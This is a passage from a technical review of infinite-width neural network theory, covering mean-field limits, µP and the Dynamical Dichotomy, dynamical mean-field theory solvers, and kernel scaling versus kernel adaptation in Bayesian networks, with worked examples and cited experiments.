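Roberts and Yaida start from a limit without feature learning and recover feature learning as a correction of order L/N. The second position is that this treats the main effect as a correction. The same architecture has another infinite-width limit, in which the features move from the first step of training. If we start from that limit, we need finite-width corrections only to account for the difference between a wide network and an infinitely wide one, not to explain feature learning.

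Four groups worked out this limit for two-layer networks in 2018: Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks*); Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; Chizat and Bach; and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos.

### The network as an average over neurons

Under 1/N scaling the output is f(x) = (1/(γ0N)) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x). Collect the weights of neuron i into a single point θᵢ = (aᵢ, wᵢ), and write ψ(x; θ) = a φ(w·x) for the contribution of a neuron with weights θ. The order of the neurons makes no difference to the sum, so the output depends only on how the neurons are spread over the space of possible weights. If ρ is the distribution of neurons over that space, then

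f(x) = (1/γ0) ∫ ψ(x; θ) ρ(θ) dθ.

At finite width, ρ consists of N spikes, each with weight 1/N, while at infinite width it can be a smooth density. Hanin (2026), in *Neural Networks*, points out that this change of variables turns networks of different widths into distributions on the same space, so we can compare them directly.

### Gradient descent as a flow of neurons

With the learning rate γ0²N from the first section, each neuron moves through weight space with velocity

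dθᵢ/dt = v(θᵢ, t), where v(θ, t) = γ0 Σⱼ Δⱼ(t) ∇θ ψ(xⱼ; θ).

The gradient ∇θψ(xⱼ; θ) is the direction of parameter change that increases the neuron's contribution at the training input xⱼ. The error Δⱼ sets the sign and strength of the push along this direction. Other neurons affect this velocity only through the errors, which depend on the average over all neurons. Physicists call such an interaction mean-field because each particle interacts with the average of the others, not with particular neighbors.

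Neurons move, but they don't appear or disappear. Their distribution therefore obeys the same conservation law as the density of a fluid:

∂ρ(θ, t)/∂t = −∇θ · ( ρ(θ, t) v(θ, t) ),

Δⱼ(t) = yⱼ − (1/γ0) ∫ ψ(xⱼ; θ′) ρ(θ′, t) dθ′.

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which the density of neurons at θ changes. The product ρv is the flow of neurons past that point, and its divergence ∇θ·(ρv) is the net outflow from a small region around it. The minus sign appears because an outflow lowers the density. In the second equation, the density determines the errors, which determine the velocity, and the velocity in turn changes the density through the first equation.

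*Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) writes this equation with an output scale α in place of 1/γ0, and notes that the equation is equivalent to gradient flow even when N is finite. Width therefore affects the dynamics only through the starting distribution, which is a set of N random points in a finite network and a smooth density in the limit.

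Differentiating the output along this flow gives the familiar equation df(x)/dt = Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) Δⱼ, with

K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇θψ(x; θ) · ∇θψ(x′; θ) ρ(θ, t) dθ.

This is the NTK, averaged over the current distribution of neurons. As γ0 goes to zero, the velocity vanishes, so ρ and the kernel stay at their initial values. The mean-field equation therefore contains the lazy limit as a special case.

The output is also linear in ρ, so the squared loss is convex in ρ even though it is not convex in the weights. The flow is a Wasserstein gradient flow, which means it is steepest descent on this loss when the distance between two distributions is measured by how far the neurons have to travel from one to the other. Convexity alone does not guarantee that training reaches the minimum, because neurons can't jump from one place to another, but deeper networks lack this convex structure.

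### An example with one input

A small case shows the distribution changing shape. Let φ be the identity, set γ0 = 1, and train on a single input x = 1 with label y. The weights a and w start as independent Gaussians with variance one. The output is then the average of aw over all neurons, and each neuron obeys

da/dt = Δ w, dw/dt = Δ a.

The sum a + w grows by a factor e^τ and the difference a − w shrinks by the same factor, where τ is the integral of the error over the training time so far. Averaging over the starting weights gives an output of

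½(e^(2τ) − e^(−2τ)) = sinh 2τ.

Training ends when this equals y, which happens at τ ≈ 0.44 for y = 1. The neurons start as a round cloud in the plane of a and w and end as an ellipse stretched along the line a = w, about 2.4 times as long as it is wide. The average of w², which is the hidden-layer kernel here, grows from 1 to cosh 2τ = √(1 + y²). This is Bordelon and Pehlevan's formula from the first section, derived here from the motion of single neurons.

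### Why deep networks need another recipe

Hanin gives two reasons why this description does not carry over directly to deeper networks. First, a neuron in a two-layer network has a fixed number of weights, but a neuron deeper in a network has N incoming weights, so the space of neuron states grows with the width. Second, every weight between two hidden layers belongs to two neurons, so the neurons are no longer separate particles.

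Putting a factor of 1/N in front of every layer after the first does not work by itself either. A sum of N terms with random signs grows only like √N, so the factor shrinks the signal to order 1/√N. At a width of 10,000, signals of order one shrink to about 0.01 after one such layer and 0.0001 after two. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) confirms that the preactivations of all layers except the first converge to zero at initialization as N grows. It also shows that, with a suitable training scheme, the network leaves this state at the first gradient step and learns features in all layers from then on.

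Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, left the scaling of every layer open and asked which choices give a sensible limit.

### A family of scalings

Consider a network with L hidden layers and an output layer. An *abc-parametrization* consists of three kinds of exponents:

- The weight matrix of layer ℓ is N^(−aₗ) times a matrix of trainable parameters.
- The trainable parameters of layer ℓ start as independent Gaussians with standard deviation N^(−bₗ).
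- The learning rate is ηN^(−c), where η does not depend on the width.

The exponents aₗ are unrelated to the output weights aᵢ of the previous pages. The output layer's exponents are aₒ and bₒ. Adding the same number to every aₗ, subtracting it from every bₗ and lowering c by twice that number leaves the training path unchanged, so some choices of exponents are equivalent.

The central quantity is the exponent m, defined so that each neuron's feature in the last hidden layer moves by about N^(−m) (Yang and Hu call this exponent r). We can find m by following one gradient step. The step changes the weight matrix of layer ℓ by a multiple of N^(−c−2aₗ), because the factor N^(−aₗ) enters once through the gradient and once through the matrix itself. When the changed matrix acts on the activations of the layer below, the sum over N neurons adds a factor of N, because these activations align with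 the ones that produced the gradient. The first layer lacks this factor because the input has a fixed dimension.

The size of the step also depends on the gradient that arrives from the output, which is proportional to the output weights. These are of order N^(−aₒ−bₒ) at the start, and one update adds a term of order N^(−2aₒ−c). The larger of the two counts. Putting the factors together gives

m = min(aₒ + bₒ, 2aₒ + c) + c − 1 + minₗ [ 2aₗ + 1(ℓ = 1) ],

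where the last minimum runs over the hidden layers and 1(ℓ = 1) equals one for the first layer and zero for the others.

Yang and Hu prove that a parametrization is *stable*, meaning that nothing grows without limit as N increases, exactly when three conditions hold:

- Signals have the right size at the start: a₁ + b₁ = 0, aₗ + bₗ = 1/2 for the other hidden layers, and aₒ + bₒ ≥ 1/2.
- The features do not blow up: m ≥ 0.
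- The output does not blow up: 2aₒ + c ≥ 1 and aₒ + bₒ + m ≥ 1.

The two inequalities in the last condition correspond to two ways of changing the output. Moving the output weights changes it by about N^(1−2aₒ−c), and moving the features changes it by about N^(1−aₒ−bₒ−m). If both inequalities are strict, both effects vanish and the network's function never changes in the limit, a case Yang and Hu call trivial. A stable parametrization is nontrivial when either inequality is an equality.

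| | 1/√N scaling | Standard, learning rate 1/N | 1/N scaling, one hidden layer | µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: first, other hidden, output | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, none, 1 | −1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| b: first, other hidden, output | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, none, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| m | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Features move as N → ∞ | no | no | yes | yes |

The second column is the PyTorch default with a smaller learning rate. If the learning rate stays constant as the width grows, then c = 0 and the formula gives m = −1 for a deep network, so one step would change the features by a factor of order N. The learning rate has to shrink as 1/N to keep the output stable, and then the features stop moving in the limit. In Yang and Hu's CIFAR-10 experiments with two-hidden-layer ReLU networks, the largest usable learning rate fell as 1/N in the standard parametrization and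 stayed constant under µP.

### Features or a kernel, but not both

Their main theorem, the Dynamical Dichotomy, is that every stable and nontrivial scaling in this family falls into exactly one of two classes. If m = 0, the features and the hidden-layer kernel change by an amount of order one in the limit. If m > 0, the limit is gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

Each neuron's features move by N^(−m). The stability condition keeps the output's linear response to this movement at most of order one, and the quadratic response contains one more factor of N^(−m). When m is positive, the quadratic and higher-order responses vanish as N → ∞, leaving only the linear response, so the model is a kernel method. When m is zero, the quadratic and all higher-order responses can be as large as the linear one.

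Yang and Hu remark that a higher-order version of kernel gradient descent, such as one obtained from a Taylor expansion at initialization, cannot be the infinite-width limit of any scaling in the family. The corrections either all disappear in the limit or all remain, so no choice of exponents keeps the dNTK term of Roberts and Yaida while removing the later terms.

The conditions also require a feature-learning network's initial output to go to zero as N grows. With m = 0, stability requires aₒ + bₒ ≥ 1, so each output weight is at most of order 1/N, and a sum of N such weights with random signs is at most of order 1/√N.

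Yang and Hu give an informal example of why outputs alone cannot determine training in such a limit. A newly initialized network computes zero everywhere, and so does a network whose ReLU neurons all happen to be switched off. A gradient step changes the first network but not the second. In a kernel limit, two networks with the same outputs would take the same next step, because the kernel is fixed and the step otherwise depends only on the outputs.

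Pretraining also has no effect in the lazy limit. In pretraining, a network first trains on one task and then reuses its features on another, commonly by replacing the last layer and training only the new one. The result depends only on the hidden-layer kernel, which pretraining does not change in the lazy limit. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining still has no effect if the second stage trains the whole network. They describe this as "a fatal weakness of the NTK theory" as a model of practical networks. This is their most concrete reason for starting from another limit, since image and language models rely heavily on pretraining.

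### Deriving µP

Some scalings with m = 0 still leave individual layers frozen. Yang and Hu therefore looked for the one in which every layer moves as much as stability allows. By the equivalence above we can set c = 0. The remaining exponents then follow in four steps:

1. Updates to the output weights should affect the output, so 2aₒ = 1 and aₒ = 1/2.
2. Movement of the features should also affect the output. With m = 0 this requires aₒ + bₒ = 1, so bₒ = 1/2.
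3. Every hidden layer should move by an amount of order one. The formula for m then requires 2aₗ + 1(ℓ = 1) = 0, so a₁ = −1/2 and aₗ = 0 for the other hidden layers.
4. Signals should have order one at the start, so bₗ = 1/2 in every hidden layer.

These are the exponents of the maximal-update parametrization (µP). If we lower any aₗ further, the features or preactivations blow up with width. The main changes from the PyTorch default are that the output weights start at size 1/N instead of 1/√N and the learning rate no longer has to shrink with width. For a network with one hidden layer, adding 1/2 to both a exponents and making the matching changes to b and c turns µP into mean-field scaling, so µP extends the 2018 theory. It is best known for letting engineers reuse a learning rate found on a narrow network in a wide one.

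Once the exponents are known, Yang and Hu derive the limit using a technique called Tensor Programs. They write the training run as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions that act on each neuron separately. A general theorem then gives, step by step, the distribution of the entries of every vector in the calculation. At any point in training, the activations of a very wide layer behave like independent draws from such a distribution. The theorem requires only mild smoothness conditions on φ and the loss, and it applies to gradient descent in discrete steps, as used in practice.

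### Word analogies and handwritten characters

Yang and Hu computed the feature-learning limit exactly for two standard tasks. The first was Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from unlabeled text. Researchers usually test the vectors on analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". The second was few-shot learning on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, where the network has to classify new characters from a handful of labeled examples, typically five. They trained the network with MAML, which looks for weights that adapt to a new task in a few gradient steps.

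On both tasks, the infinitely wide feature-learning network did better than the lazy-limit baselines and networks of finite width. The finite networks approached its performance as they became wider. Yang and Hu also plotted the learned vectors for large US cities and states. The vectors from the lazy limit were essentially random, but in networks that learned features, the cities separated from the states, more clearly at infinite width than at width 64.

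The trend with width is the most informative part of these results. Under µP, the wider networks moved toward the better-performing limit. If large width itself suppressed feature learning, they should have moved toward the lazy baseline instead.

However, the networks were very simple. *Efficient Computation of Deep Nonlinear Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features*, a 2022 follow-up, reports that the µP limit had closed the gap to finite networks only for linear models with one hidden layer, because it was too hard to compute for deep nonlinear ones. The follow-up replaces it with the π-limit, which comes from projecting the gradients during gradient descent. This limit outperformed normally trained finite networks on CIFAR-10 and Omniglot. The result shows that deep infinite networks can learn useful features, but it does not test how closely the µP limit describes ordinary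 training, because the training method is different.

### What the dichotomy implies for finite networks

The theorem concerns the limit as N goes to infinity, and Yang and Hu stress that it does not contradict the feature learning seen in finite networks with standard scaling. A single finite network belongs to neither class. For example, a two-layer network of width 10,000 under 1/√N scaling is also a network under 1/N scaling with γ0 = 0.01, and nothing about the network determines which scaling to keep as we widen it.

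The theorem also assumes fixed depth and fixed training time. It therefore does not cover the joint limit of Hanin and Nica, in which depth grows with width and the kernel keeps changing under 1/√N scaling. It also does not exclude a toy model that Yang and Hu mention, in which a large learning rate takes the network out of the kernel regime after a time that grows with the logarithm of the width. Their proof assumes that φ is tanh or a smooth approximation to ReLU, though they expect the classification to hold more widely. The classification fails for a linear network with one hidden layer if only the first layer trains, because the features change but the output still follows a fixed kernel.

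None of this refutes Roberts and Yaida, who never claimed that their corrections survive at infinite width and fixed depth. But it does narrow the first position, because the corrected theory cannot be exact in any infinite-width limit of this family. Its accuracy therefore depends on the actual value of L/N and the size of the neglected terms.

### A nontrivial classical theory

A 2026 LessWrong discussion used an analogy from physics to explain the difference between the two positions. It began under LawrenceC's post *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, which is about the failure of older theories of generalization. LawrenceC remembered mean-field theory as handling higher-order interactions than earlier approaches could. Dmitry Vaintrob replied that mean-field theory is of lower order, and that it is to the NTK what classical mechanics is to quantum mechanics. According to Vaintrob,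 the expansion around the NTK always starts from a trivial classical theory, although nontrivial ones also exist.

In quantum mechanics, Planck's constant ħ controls the size of fluctuations around the classical motion. The classical motion can be trivial, as for a ball at rest at the bottom of a bowl, which moves only through fluctuations. It can also be nontrivial. A planet in orbit travels a long way even though quantum corrections to its path are negligible.

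For neural networks, 1/N plays the role of ħ. In Hanin's sketch of the infinite-width limit, each possible history of the kernels during training contributes a factor of the form e^(−N·S), where S is a function of that history, much as quantum theory assigns each path a factor e^(iS/ħ). When N is large or ħ is small, a single history dominates. In the lazy limit, the kernels stay constant throughout this history, whereas at fixed γ0 they change according to the equations of dynamical mean-field theory.

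The first half of Vaintrob's comparison is looser than the second, because the lazy limit is also the leading term of an expansion in 1/N and so is just as classical as the mean-field limit. The difference is that the lazy solution is at rest and the mean-field solution is in motion. So the features can move a long way while the corrections stay small, just as a planet can travel a long orbit with only small quantum effects. We need error bounds and measurements, not the analogy, to tell whether the corrections are small for a given network.

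LawrenceC accepted the argument and described the history of this research in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The post credits the mean-field and Tensor Programs work with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions, but says a theory of why trained networks generalize, and of which features they learn, is still far off.

### Independent neurons and structured computations

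Hanin notes that in the mean-field limit, as N goes to infinity, any fixed number of neurons in a two-layer network become statistically independent at every time during training. This property, which mathematicians call propagation of chaos, seems to conflict with feature learning because a useful computation appears to need neurons that work together.

In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren explain how both can be true by distinguishing a single neuron in the foreground from the background, to which all the neurons contribute. They compare the neuron to a bakery in a large economy. The economy affects the bakery, but if the bakery closed, there would be no noticeable effect on the economy. All the businesses together make up the economy, though, so the two descriptions have to agree. In a neural network, the background determines each neuron's probability distribution, and the neurons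 drawn from that distribution have to add up to the same background.

The independence is thus conditional on the background, which in the example with one input is the single number τ. Given τ, a neuron's final weights depend only on its own starting weights. But τ has to satisfy sinh 2τ = y, which is a condition on the whole population.

The shape of the distribution determines what the network computes. For example, a network can multiply two numbers p and q by using the identity 4pq = (p + q)² − (p − q)². Its neurons need input weights that point along the two diagonals of the plane, with positive output weights for one diagonal and negative output weights for the other. The right fraction of neurons must lie in each direction, but individual neurons don't have to be paired. Drawing a large number N of neurons independently from the distribution gives the right fractions with an error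 of about 1/√N.

Dmitry and Lauren tested this picture on a wide two-layer network with two inputs. After training, the input weights of its neurons formed a pattern like a four-leaf clover. They then held this network fixed as the background and separately trained 2,048 new neurons, each from random weights, to fit the difference between the target and the background network's output. The new neurons did not interact, but together they formed the same clover pattern, and a network built from them had a very similar loss. With a background closer to the lazy limit, the new neurons did not match the background.

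The result is a direct check of self-consistency, but it is visual and covers only one small task. Two-layer networks are also the most favorable case, since Dmitry and Lauren expect the method to work less well for phenomena that depend strongly on depth. They cite research by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel on modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face) as a larger success. In that work, the theory predicts the distribution of the neurons' weights, including the trigonometric method the network uses to compute the sum, and the amount of data at which the network switches from memorizing to generalizing.

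### Infinite depth

Yang and Hu let the width go to infinity at fixed depth. More recent research also sends the depth to infinity, using residual networks in which each layer adds a small update to the signal h that passes through it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + (1/√(LN)) Wₗ φ(h(ℓ − 1)).

The factor 1/√L keeps the signal from growing with the number of layers L, because L independent updates of size 1/√L add up to order one. Under this scaling, called depth-µP, the signal at each neuron approaches a continuous random path as the number of layers grows. A stochastic differential equation describes this path, with the layer number acting as time.

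The difficulty in training is that gradients travel backward through the same matrices Wₗ that carried the signal forward, which correlates the two. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) prove in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* that at initialization the effect of these correlations shrinks as the width grows, regardless of depth. During training, part of the effect survives even at infinite width, but it contributes only about 1/L² per layer, compared with 1/L for the main effect of a gradient step. Summed over L layers, the surviving part is about 1/L and vanishes as the depth grows, while the main effect stays of order one.

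They could therefore write down a limit in which the forward and backward passes use independent random matrices but the features still change during training. They trained networks of width 128 on CIFAR-10, both normally and with a backward pass that started from an independent copy of the initial weights. Under depth-µP, the two versions had nearly the same loss curves even at moderate depth. The curves differed in deep networks without residual connections and in residual networks without the 1/√L factor.

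Depth has a different effect here than in the first position. In the networks of Roberts and Yaida, adding depth at a given width increases both feature learning and random variation. Increasing either depth or width brings the residual networks of Yao and colleagues closer to their limit, and their features still change during training. The proof so far covers residual blocks with a single weight matrix and assumes the features and gradients do not become degenerate during training.

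## Dynamical mean-field theory and adaptive kernels: how the feature-learning limit is solved

The limit at fixed γ0 is a useful starting point only if we can calculate how a network behaves in that limit. For a two-layer network, the flow equation of the previous section determines this in principle, but it describes a density over all the weights of a neuron. For small color photographs with 3,072 pixel values, this density is defined over a 3,073-dimensional space. In deeper networks, the number of dimensions also grows with the width.

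Bordelon and Pehlevan avoid both problems by tracking how a neuron responds to the training inputs rather than its weights. Their method, dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), comes from the physics of disordered systems, where many units also interact through random couplings and the goal is to find equations for a typical unit.

### One neuron and the kernels it helps to form

Take the two-layer network with 1/N scaling and let P be the number of training examples. On the training input xₖ, a neuron has the preactivation hₖ = w·xₖ. Integrating gradient flow over time gives

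hₖ(t) = hₖ(0) + γ0 ∫₀ᵗ Σⱼ Δⱼ(s) a(s) φ′(hⱼ(s)) xⱼ·xₖ ds,

a(t) = a(0) + γ0 ∫₀ᵗ Σⱼ Δⱼ(s) φ(hⱼ(s)) ds.

The output weight a(0) starts as a Gaussian with variance one, and the P numbers hₖ(0) start as joint Gaussians with covariances xⱼ·xₖ. Given these starting values, the errors Δⱼ(s) determine the neuron's path. We need only P + 1 numbers per neuron at each time, however many pixels the inputs have.

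The errors depend on the whole population of neurons through two kernels, the order parameters of the theory:

Φⱼₖ(t, s) = ⟨φ(hⱼ(t)) φ(hₖ(s))⟩, Gⱼₖ(t, s) = ⟨gⱼ(t) gₖ(s)⟩, with gⱼ = a φ′(hⱼ).

The angle brackets are averages over neurons. The feature kernel Φ compares the hidden layer's response to input j at time t with its response to input k at time s. The gradient kernel G does the same for gⱼ, which measures how sensitive the output is to the neuron's preactivation. At equal times, the two kernels together give the NTK:

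df(xₖ)/dt = Σⱼ [ Φₖⱼ(t, t) + Gₖⱼ(t, t) xₖ·xⱼ ] Δⱼ(t).

In these equations, the kernels determine the errors, the errors change the neurons, and averages over the neurons give the kernels. A solution is a set of kernels that these three steps leave unchanged.

The one-input example from the previous section, with φ the identity, γ0 = 1 and y = 1, shows how the loop converges. We first assume that both kernels stay at 1, as in the lazy limit. The error then decays as e^(−2t), and neurons that evolve under this error end with ⟨w²⟩ = cosh 1 ≈ 1.54. This is too large, because a growing kernel would have removed the error sooner. Putting the new kernels back into the equation for the output and repeating the calculation gives about 1.407, close to the exact value of √2 ≈ 1.414.

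### The solver and its cost

For most nonlinear functions φ, the averages have no closed formula. Bordelon and Pehlevan estimate them by sampling, in a procedure that alternates between neurons and kernels:

1. Guess the kernels and solve the output equation for the errors.
2. Draw a set of sample neurons with random starting values.
3. Follow each sample neuron through training under the current errors and kernels.
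4. Average over the samples to get new estimates of the kernels.
5. Mix the new estimates with the old ones, giving the new ones a weight of 0.6, and repeat.

For a network with three hidden layers, the kernels usually converge in about 15 rounds. Mixing lets the solver use fewer samples, because the estimates then draw on samples from several rounds. Before this method, the time needed for an exact calculation with Yang and Hu's approach grew exponentially with the number of training steps.

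The new procedure still needs a lot of memory and computation. With P examples and T time steps, each layer's kernels are matrices with PT rows and columns. Storing them takes about P²T² numbers, and multiplying them takes about P³T³ operations. Training an ordinary network of width N takes about PN²T operations, so the operation counts are equal when N = PT. For 10 examples and 100 time steps, that width is 1,000. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 1,000 steps, it is 50 million, and a single kernel would contain 2.5 × 10¹⁵ numbers.

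Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, describe this as a common pitfall, since the equations presented as a theory's solution can be harder to solve than the network is to train. DMFT is therefore less useful as a replacement for training than as a way to identify which quantities matter and to check less computationally demanding approximations against an exact answer.

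### What changes with depth

In a two-layer network, the random part of a neuron's preactivation is its initial value, and the theory needs only equal-time kernels. Deeper networks require kernels across pairs of times, because the random initial weights of a layer act on activations that change during training. The random part of the preactivation therefore becomes a function of time, u(t). It is Gaussian, and its covariance between times t and s is the feature kernel Φ(t, s) of the layer below. The feedback from above also has a random part, r(t), whose covariance is the gradient kernel of the layer above.

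The other change comes from the initial weights that the forward and backward passes share. A neuron's past feedback signals have changed the layer below, and the changed layer acts on the neuron through the same weights. An extra term accounts for this echo:

hₖ(t) = uₖ(t) + γ0 ∫₀ᵗ Σⱼ [ Aₖⱼ(t, s) + Δⱼ(s) Φₖⱼ(t, s) ] gⱼ(s) ds.

Here Φ and A belong to the layer below, and A measures how much that layer's activations at time t respond to a small change in their feedback at the earlier time s. A similar equation with a response kernel B describes the backward signal. The solver has to find these response kernels along with Φ and G.

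Leaving out A and B would simplify the problem considerably. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that this works near the lazy limit and early in training, but fails later in training when γ0 is large. In linear networks with five hidden layers and γ0 = 1.5, it underestimated how far the kernels moved. At fixed depth the simplification is uncontrolled, since making the network wider does not reduce the error. In the residual networks of Yao and colleagues, it becomes accurate as the depth grows.

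Deep linear networks need no sampling, because when φ is the identity every preactivation stays Gaussian and the loop reduces to matrix equations for the kernels. Solving these equations shows that, at the same γ0, kernels change more in deeper networks.

### Comparison with trained networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan trained a tanh network with three hidden layers of width 2,500 on ten CIFAR-10 images and solved the DMFT equations for the same images. The theory reproduced the loss curves at several values of γ0, the distribution of preactivations before and after training, and the kernels of every layer. They then varied the width at fixed γ0, with ten random initializations per width, and measured the cosine similarity between predicted and actual kernels. Agreement was nearly perfect at widths of about 500 and above. The remaining errors were largest in the later layers for the feature kernels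 and in the early layers for the gradient kernels, as one would expect if random variation accumulates as each signal passes through the network.

Ten images are enough to check the equations but not to study generalization. The experiment shows that the infinite-width limit accurately describes how wide networks train when the data set is tiny compared with the width.

They also trained a two-layer ReLU network of width 2,000. Its preactivation distribution stayed close to Gaussian at small γ0 but became asymmetric and heavy-tailed at large γ0, which DMFT reproduced. Any method that assumes Gaussian preactivations is therefore approximate for such a network, even at infinite width.

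### Training to equilibrium

Much of the cost of DMFT comes from keeping track of time. Another family of theories avoids this by adding weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, and random noise to gradient descent. With this method, called Langevin training, the weights eventually reach an equilibrium. They keep moving, but their probability distribution no longer changes:

p(θ) ∝ exp( −loss/σ² − ‖θ‖²/2 ),

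where σ² is the strength of the noise and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. This is also the result of Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior on the weights. The unknown kernels are now P × P matrices without time indices.

Networks can take a long time to reach equilibrium. Ringel and colleagues acknowledge this but report that in practice the outputs and preactivations of large networks settle reasonably fast. But in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021) found that the output layer of their deeper networks stopped depending on its earlier state within about 1,000 passes through the data, while the input layer could need a million or more. They had to average over 98 separately initialized networks in one experiment and 234 in another. Ordinary training stops much earlier, so an equilibrium theory describes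 it only if the final state depends little on the path training took.

Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, distinguish two main views of feature learning in Bayesian networks. In kernel scaling, training multiplies the lazy-limit kernel by a number, while in kernel adaptation it can also change the kernel's shape. They trace kernel scaling to Li and Sompolinsky and kernel adaptation to Seroussi and colleagues, and they class both as non-perturbative because the kernel comes from a self-consistent equation. Ringel and colleagues make the same distinction and list both, along with perturbation theory, as approximation schemes for the feature-learning regime.

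### Kernel scaling: one number

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, study linear networks with 1/√N scaling. Instead of holding P fixed, they let the width, the number of examples and the input dimension grow together at fixed ratios. They integrate over the weights one layer at a time, starting at the output. Each integration leaves an expression of the same form for the remaining layers, except that a number now multiplies the kernel. After the last of L hidden layers, with no noise and a prior weight variance of one, this number u satisfies

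1 − u = (P/N) (1 − R/u^L), with R = yᵀX⁻¹y / P.

Here y is the vector of labels and X is the matrix of inner products between inputs, in suitable units. R compares the size of the labels with the size expected under the prior, and is about 1 for labels generated by a random network. As P/N goes to zero, u goes to 1 and we recover the lazy result. With one hidden layer and P/N = 0.5, labels twice as large as expected (R = 4) give u ≈ 1.69, and labels half as large as expected (R = 0.25) give u ≈ 0.68.

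The average prediction does not depend on u, because the kernel appears once directly and once as an inverse in noiseless kernel regression, so a constant factor cancels. The variance of predictions across the networks in the equilibrium distribution does change, and is u^L times the lazy value. Because a smaller variance means a smaller average error, narrower networks generalize better when the labels are small, and wider ones do when the labels are large.

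The hidden kernels do change shape slightly. For one hidden layer, orthonormal inputs and labels of ±1, Li and Sompolinsky's formula gives the average hidden-layer kernel as

(1 − 1/N) I + yyᵀ/N.

Each entry changes by only 1/N, and they conclude that the average kernel equals the lazy one to leading order. Along the direction of the labels, however, the P small changes add up to P/N. With P = 1,000 and N = 2,000, the kernel grows by 50% in that one direction out of a thousand, but its relative change as a whole is only about 1.6%. As N and P grow in this ratio, this report's whole-kernel measure goes to zero, while the growth along the labels stays at 50%. The measure averages over all directions, so it can miss a change in the one that matters for the task.

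These results are exact for linear networks in the joint limit. Li and Sompolinsky also propose a heuristic extension to ReLU networks, which agreed with their simulations at modest depth as long as the width was not too small. They do not expect the theory to be exact for ReLU networks, because they can no longer carry out any of the integrations.

### Kernel adaptation: a Gaussian with a learned shape

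Seroussi and colleagues allow the whole covariance of the preactivations to change. They distinguish two matrices for each layer. One, Q, is the covariance that the layer below would produce on its own. The other, H, is the covariance that the preactivations really have once the layers above have influenced them through the training data. In the lazy limit, the two are equal. If the last hidden layer is linear and its output weights have a prior variance of 1/N, their equation for that layer is

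H⁻¹ = Q⁻¹ − (1/N) [ δδᵀ − (H + σ²I)⁻¹ ], with δ = (y − f)/σ²,

where f is the vector of average outputs on the training inputs.

The inverse of a covariance acts like the stiffness of a spring. Subtracting δδᵀ makes the layer softer in the direction of the remaining training error, so that its neurons vary more in that direction and the network can fit the labels more easily. The last term usually has little effect. Without it, we can invert the equation:

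H = Q + Qδ(Qδ)ᵀ / ( N(1 − χ) ), with χ = δᵀQδ/N.

Seroussi and colleagues call χ the feature-learning scale. It contains a sum over all pairs of training examples, so it is proportional to the training error times P²/N. It can therefore be of order one even when 1/N is tiny. Their theory keeps every power of χ and treats only 1/N as small. An expansion in 1/N cannot separate the two, because χ also shrinks as 1/N.

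For a convolutional network with one hidden layer, C channels and 1,600 training examples, the training error of the lazy limit gives χ ≈ 633/C. First-order perturbation theory then works only if C is much larger than 633, and at C = 320 the factor 1/(1 − χ) is negative. In the full equations, the error falls as the kernel adapts, which keeps χ below one. The solution of these equations matched trained networks with 320 and 640 channels, even where the typical test error was about half that of the lazy limit.

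### How good is the Gaussian assumption?

This theory makes two approximations. The first is a mean-field approximation, in which each layer interacts with its neighbors only through kernels averaged over many neurons. It becomes exact as N grows with the number of examples fixed. The second replaces the true distribution of each neuron's preactivations across the training inputs with the closest Gaussian. Physicists call this a closure because it closes an otherwise endless set of equations for higher cumulants.

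The mean-field step can fail if P is comparable to N. In the example with 1,000 orthonormal inputs and a width of 2,000, the equation for H gives 37% growth along the labels, compared with 50% in Li and Sompolinsky's exact result. The Gaussian assumption is exact for linear networks, so the difference comes entirely from replacing fluctuating kernels and outputs with averages. Seroussi and colleagues exclude this case by requiring either mean-field scaling for fully connected networks or a convolutional network whose output layer has many inputs.

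The Gaussian assumption raises a different issue, since increasing N does not make it more accurate. Seroussi and colleagues argue that it holds when the input dimension and the number of examples are large and the kernel has many eigenvalues of similar size, so that no single direction dominates. Their experiments support this condition:

- In a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on up to 1,024 examples labeled by a small "teacher" network, the variance of the first-layer weights grew two to three times beyond the lazy value in the teacher's direction and stayed the same in all others. The weights came closer to a Gaussian as the problem got larger.
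- In a convolutional network with two hidden layers, the variance of the input weights was 0.254 along the teacher's direction and 0.039 along random ones. Both distributions were almost perfectly Gaussian.
- In a five-layer convolutional network trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, most preactivations were close to Gaussian, but the first two layers deviated in their leading direction, where a few large eigenvalues dominated.

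The first two tests use random Gaussian inputs or simple teachers, which favor the assumption. The third is more realistic and is the only one with clear deviations. A low-dimensional task can break the assumption completely. Dmitry and Lauren found that the weights of a network with two inputs were distributed in the shape of a four-leaf clover, which a Gaussian cannot represent because its contours are ellipses.

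### Adaptive kernels without the Gaussian assumption

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, drop the Gaussian assumption. They use the scaling of the second position and take N to infinity with P and γ0 fixed. Under 1/N scaling, a random network's output is close to zero and the prior would keep it there, so they multiply the loss by γ0²N to make the data's influence comparable to the prior's.

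If the noisy network first reaches equilibrium and the width then goes to infinity, its prediction is

f(x) = Φ(x)ᵀ (Φ + σ²I)⁻¹ y.

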